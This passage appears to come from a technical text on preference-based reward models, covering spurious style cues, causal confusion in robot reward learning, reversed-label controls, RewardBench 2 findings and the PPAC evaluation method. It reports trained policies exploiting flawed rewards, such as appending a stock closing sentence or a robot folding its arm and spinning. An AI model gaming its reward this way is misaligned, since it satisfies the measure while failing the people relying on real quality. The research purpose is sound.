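When two policies rarely produce similar replies, a reward model can identify the source from a single clue and learn little about quality. For example, if the preferred policy ends almost every reply with "I hope this helps" and the other almost never does, a reward model can fit most labels by giving that sentence a high score.

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair's influence on training is proportional to $1 - \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the current score gap in favour of the preferred reply. This factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and about 0.000045 when the gap is 10. Once the closing sentence adds 10 points to the gap, a typical pair has about 11,000 times less influence than at the start, so the reward model learns almost nothing more about whether the answers are correct.

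The problem becomes visible when a new policy is trained on the reward model. The policy soon learns to collect the 10 points by adding the closing sentence to every reply. After that, only the poorly learned part of the reward distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

Low similarity between replies is common in preference data. Geng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the preferred and rejected texts, where 1 means the same direction. The average was between 0.11 and 0.12 for their three size-ordered datasets and for the original Tülu 3 pairs. In a size-ordered dataset, one model writes all the preferred replies, so its style alone can be enough to predict the label. Style was less useful for this in the Tülu 3 data, where replies from many models could be either preferred or rejected.

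Using more than two policies reduces the risk that one clue explains every label. D-REX compares several noise levels, and POLAR draws on 184 policies, any of which can write the reference. Stopping training early can also limit the scores. Choosing two very similar policies keeps the labels hard to predict, but the difference in quality may be too small for the student to learn from.

### Reward models that learn the wrong cause

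A reward model can fail even if every label is correct and it predicts preferences on unseen pairs accurately. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this systematically on simulated robots. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy, as D-REX does with a cloned policy, but labelled the trajectories with the true reward. They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs for each task, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on its scores.

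| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon towards the back of the head therefore almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

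In the training data for the reaching task, fast joint movement happened to correlate with slightly higher rewards, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this policy an average of 45.0 and the successful policy only 3.4. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward successfully, and the error was in the reward itself.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the reward model had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Hiding a relevant input also caused failures. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A robot with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained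 on the true reward.

These experiments also limit the reassuring result about scattered label errors, because they show that such errors can preserve the ranking of familiar behaviour and still make a reward less reliable elsewhere. Tien and colleagues introduced several kinds of error, including one that reversed a random 10% of labels. Test accuracy stayed high, but the trained policies became much worse. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on the original trajectories, but further from it on the states that the new policies visited.

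Penalising the robot for leaving the training data made performance worse. The penalty relied on another trained network, a discriminator, which the policy could also exploit. A more direct remedy is to add examples that separate the real cause from features that usually accompany it, such as feeding trajectories that pass behind the head. For language models, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds approximate counterfactual examples to the preference data to separate features that make an answer good from those that merely correlate with good answers.

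### Reversed labels as a control

A student that improves after training on source labels may have benefited from the training itself rather than from the order of the replies. Reversing every label and training again can help separate the two effects. In the heading experiment, training on reversed labels reduced the average to 1.1 headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the order of the replies caused the increase to 81.1.

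The control is especially important for reasoning models. Lee and colleagues found that a student model improved in mathematics even when the training labels ranked incorrect solutions above correct ones. On science questions, it scored 57.26% when the labels favored correct solutions and 56.63% when they favored incorrect ones. A benchmark gain is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

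Reversing labels shows whether their order matters, but not why. The effect would be large whether the preferred replies were more accurate or merely had more headings. Testing for a bias toward a particular feature requires changing that feature while keeping the rest of the reply as similar as possible.

### Testing the reward on new policies

Unseen pairs from the original two policies are a weak test of a reward model, because they contain the same stylistic clues and shared flaws as the training data. Replies from other policies are more informative. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its family, slightly more than other reward models do. It also found that reward models trained on Tülu preference data favoured Tülu models' replies more than reward models trained on the Skywork dataset did. A good test set therefore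 includes replies from families that supplied neither the reward model's base model nor its training data.

The most direct way to test a reward is to train a policy on it and assess the policy's behaviour using human judges or gold answers. Comparing the trained policy with a known good one, as Tien and colleagues do, can then show whether a failure came from the reward or from reinforcement learning. But each candidate reward requires training a new policy.

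Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, propose a cheaper test called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). It checks whether a candidate reward puts a series of policies in the expected order. It assumes that one optimal policy produced all the preferred trajectories and that one worse policy produced all the rejected ones. The procedure is as follows:

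1. Estimate the expert's action values, $Q_E$, from the preferred trajectories.
2. Train a starting policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Create a series of policies by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions with higher values: $\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,e^{Q_E(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ controls the size of each step.
4. Run the policies from the starting states in the dataset and rank them by their returns under the candidate reward.
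5. Calculate the rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 created the policies, and average it over the starting states.

A coefficient of 1 means that the two orders match, and −1 means that they are reversed. Potential shaping doesn't affect the result.

Wang and colleagues compared PPAC with an earlier measure that checks only whether a reward agrees with the original preference pairs. They tested both on a grid puzzle and on Half-Cheetah, using rewards of known quality.

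| Candidate reward | Pairwise check, both tasks | PPAC, grid puzzle | PPAC, Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The pairwise check gave a perfect score to rewards with serious flaws, because the preferred and rejected policies differed so much that even a flawed reward could rank them correctly. The intermediate policies made PPAC more sensitive. Wang and colleagues also tried creating the series of policies by adding noise to a cloned policy, as D-REX does. On the grid puzzle, this version scored the reward with a small unrelated bonus higher (0.91) than the true reward (0.83).

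PPAC's own series can also be in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues say that every exact update improves the policy from every state, but the low-battery robot is a counterexample. Suppose the rejected policy goes left or right with equal probability and, after going right, finds the strong charger 1% of the time and otherwise receives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy's value is 0.51. One update with $\alpha = 1$ makes the robot go right 69% of the time, but it still finds the charger only 7% of the time, so its value falls to 0.40. This happens because the update uses the expert's value for going right, 1.8, which is correct only if the robot acts like the expert afterwards. Further updates eventually fix the problem, but the true reward would rank the first two policies in the opposite order from PPAC. The true reward's scores of 0.98 and 0.99 suggest that this rarely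 happened in the two test tasks.

Assuming that the preferred policy is optimal is a bigger problem for source labels. In the experiments with small language models, the preferred model was often no better than the student. If PPAC treated such a model as the expert, a reward that favoured the model's faults could score higher than one that penalised them. Wang and colleagues also caution that a high coefficient is evidence for a reward only on the kinds of behaviour that the trajectories cover.
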